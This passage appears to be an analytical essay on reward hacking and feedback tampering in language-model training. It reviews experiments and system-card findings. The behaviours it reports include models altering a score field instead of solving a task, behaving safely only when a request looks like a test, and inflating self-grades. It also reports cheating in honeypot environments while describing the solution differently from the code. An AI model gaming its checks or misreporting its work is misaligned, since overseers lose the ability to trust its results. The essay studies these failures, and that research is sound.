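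An invented example shows why the frequency of audits matters. Suppose a claim of success scores 1 point unless an audit exposes it as false, in which case it scores −1, and an admission of failure scores 0. If auditors check a share p of the claims, a false one scores (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average, so lying scores better than admitting failure unless they check at least half. If an exposed false claim scores −9 instead, checking a tenth is enough to remove that advantage.

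Chen's team built three other games:

- Models received harmful requests in different writing styles, and learned to behave safely when the style suggested a test and unsafely otherwise.
- Models wrote summaries for a reward based on word overlap, and their summaries scored well but became less useful to readers.
- Models submitted code to an automated evaluation pipeline, and learned to alter a score field instead of solving the task.

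In the audit and writing-style games, models found the exploit by chance, received a reward and repeated it, as in the simple arithmetic for the accidental fault. Exploits learned in one game carried over to other games and to "student" models that the researchers trained on a cheating model's outputs. Since the researchers planted the loopholes, the games show that models will find and spread such exploits, but not how often ordinary training contains such loopholes.

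IBM Research says these behaviours differ from standard reward hacking because they can arise even when the reward is correctly specified. That is hard to reconcile with the summaries, where the reward was word overlap and the models maximised it. It fits the altered score much better, because the intended rule was sound and the model bypassed it.

### Honest judges and a biased model

In all these experiments, either the score stops matching the quality of the work or the model bypasses the scoring. Hahm and colleagues describe a case in which judges read each response, prefer the better one and truthfully report that preference, but training still makes the model worse in one respect.

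Developers often train language models by asking people which of two responses is better. A separate program, the reward model, then learns to assign each response a number r, on the assumption that

P(people choose A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ converts any difference into a probability. The language model is then trained to produce responses with high numbers. The comparisons record which response won but not why. The language model also wrote both responses, so it influences what the judges can choose between.

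The researchers used this gap to plant a harmless test bias. They trained the model Qwen2.5-7B so that when a request contained the phrase "can you", about half of its responses were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. They then sampled four responses to each of 5,120 requests and had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst responses to each request became a training pair.

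In 41.21% of the pairs, the winner mentioned AI and the loser did not. The reverse happened in 0.12%. Human judges gave similar results, with 36.05% and 1.31%. After training on these preferences, the share of responses mentioning AI rose from 19.4% to almost 100%.

The word "AI" spread because the answers containing it were better, not because the judges favoured the word. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of responses with similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The bias also did not grow when they trained another model whose biased and unbiased responses were about equally good.

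The effect also appeared with nine more serious biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation. For these, the researchers sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward, instead of retraining the model on the rewards. The bias became more common as the number of responses increased. In a version of the "AI" experiment without a trigger phrase, the results were close to those expected if a biased response always wins. If a share p of responses carry the bias, the winner of N responses is unbiased only when all N are, so the expected share of biased winners is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

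| Responses to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured share with the bias | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Share if a biased response always won | 45.4% | 70.2% | 91.1% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |

#### Looking for the faulty link

No link in this process resembles the climber's nerves or the gunman's pigs. The judges perceive the responses correctly. They choose the better one intentionally and for the right reason, and the software records their choices faithfully. A closer parallel is Paul's second gardener, who pumps poisoned water only for his wages. The judges reward a response for its quality, and the bias comes with it as a side effect. (The comparison is an inference, and the judges, unlike the gardener, may not know what else they are encouraging.)

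The judges' standard already counted against the word "AI", as the matched pairs show. Asking judges to penalise the word a little more would not change many of their choices, because a good answer with an irrelevant word in it is still better than a poor answer without one. This is an objection to the view that the signal is badly specified and the channel is sound. On that view, the designer asked which response was better overall and received true answers, and should have asked about the word separately if it mattered.

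A clearer fault appears one step later, where the reward model's scores diverge from the judge's preferences. On matched pairs, the reward model scored the response that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time, although GPT-4.1, whose rankings it was trained on, usually ranked the other higher. The labels contained almost no examples of a good unbiased answer beating a good biased one, so they gave the reward model little evidence that mentioning AI should count against a response.

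This fault can affect models that had no such bias built in. When the researchers used the same preferences to train two ordinary models, the share of biased responses rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In another test, the bias grew even when only 5% of the preference pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser.

However, the reward model's mistake can't fully explain the bias. Hahm and colleagues also tried four reward models from elsewhere, all of which scored responses without the word above matched responses with it. Choosing the best of several responses still increased the bias, because most of the original model's good answers were biased. Here every judgement is accurate and the feedback channel is working correctly, so the fault lies in the responses the model generates.

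"Alignment tampering" covers two different problems. In one, the reward model generalises wrongly from correct labels, which is a failure in the feedback channel. In the other, an accurate selector picks from a poor set of options, which is hard to call corruption. Hahm and colleagues say that the model manipulates the reward "not to maximize rewards but to reinforce undesired behaviors", which suggests that the model has a purpose. But they gave the model its habit themselves, and their results would have been the same whether or not it had any aim. They leave open whether ordinary training produces such a strong link between quality and bias.

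The remedies that reduced the bias also limited gains in quality. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features held the bias to 59% and 67% of responses, but the models trained with them beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the bias reached 100% of responses and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model reduced the bias by the fifth round, but quality improved more slowly. A method that doesn't separate quality from bias can only trade one for the other. The obvious alternative is to give judges good answers without the bias, which requires knowing what the bias is.

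### Where the verdicts split

The five criteria agree about the altered score in Chen's fourth game, but not about the self-grades or the amplified bias.

| Criterion | Altered score (IBM Research) | Inflated self-grade (Africa and Ting) | Amplified bias (Hahm and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reject | Accept, if the plan was only to use the model's grade | Accept |
| Permitted route | Reject | Accept | Accept, unless the designer has identified the bias |
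| Tracking | Reject | Reject | Accept the labels, reject the reward model trained on them |
| Normal working | Reject | Reject, if the grade's function is to report quality | Accept each part, doubtful for the whole |
| Informed endorsement | Reject | Reject | Accept each label, reject the set |

The choice of criterion makes no difference for the altered score. The designer of such a pipeline meant the score to come from the solution, but the model used a route that bypasses the solution, so the score no longer provides any information about the code. The overwritten score in the grading cases is just as easy to classify, for the same reasons.

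The inflated self-grade passes the criteria that concern only how a score arises, but fails those that test whether the score is accurate. The researchers made the model's grade its reward, so the grade reached training as they planned. A diagram of permitted routes can't be used to distinguish an honest grade from an inflated one, because both are the same kind of act and follow the same arrow. Adding that the designer implicitly planned for honest grades makes the plan criterion depend on the grade's accuracy. Tracking identifies the fault directly, since the grade stays near 1 whatever the quality of the summary.

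Most of the criteria give two answers about the amplified bias, depending on how much of the feedback we consider. A designer who knew everything about a single comparison would be happy for the model to learn from it, but would refuse to train on thousands of comparisons in which nearly all the good answers promote one brand. Asking about every score that arrives by the same route helped with the true overwrite, but it doesn't settle this case, because each score would be acceptable alone. The difficulty doesn't arise in the eight grading cases, since each contains a single score.

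ARC's test for the normal reason is also unreliable here. If the designer's trusted examples come from the same model, most of the highly rewarded answers among them carry the bias. The bias may then count as part of the normal reason, like the filing program's extra point for long reports.

### What the labels in use rely on

Developers have to label a model's misbehaviour even when the criteria conflict. They report it in system cards, which they publish when they release a model to describe its training and testing. The labels in these cards and in outside tests are based on three kinds of evidence.

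The simplest criterion is a list of forbidden acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September 2026, lists tests of whether the model respects warnings and automatic reviews, and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot (a tempting shortcut left as a trap) during difficult problems. Such tests don't require a measure of how good the work is. They work like a plan with the exclusions written down, so they miss any route that nobody thought to forbid. OpenAI warns in its change log that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

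A second kind of evidence is a gap between the truth and either the score or the model's account of its work, as in grade inflation. According to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the card for Anthropic's newest models has neighbouring sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks. (The two names belong to one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) An impossible task makes the gap easy to find, because a model that passes must have done something other than the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", a name that suggests a gap between what a model says about an obstacle to its work and what happened.

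Often there is no independent truth to check a label against, so it depends on a judge's opinion. For example, OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" for a model's written reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded, and treats "oversight gaming" as a separate category. Someone has to read the reasoning and decide whether it qualifies. A model that reasons about its grader may still answer honestly, just as a student who thinks about the examiner may.

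Anthropic also uses a judge to measure whether Mythos 5.2 recognises tests. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

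An outside test suggests that models may cheat less when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one honeypot environment, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The test took a few days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. A report covered by Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, finds that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, but this could mean only that they cheat less when they recognise a test.

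Across a larger set of environments in the same investigation, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. The runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating also show how easily a judge can be misled. peralice skimmed them and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the solutions used different numbers from the ones the model had described, and that the difference mattered.
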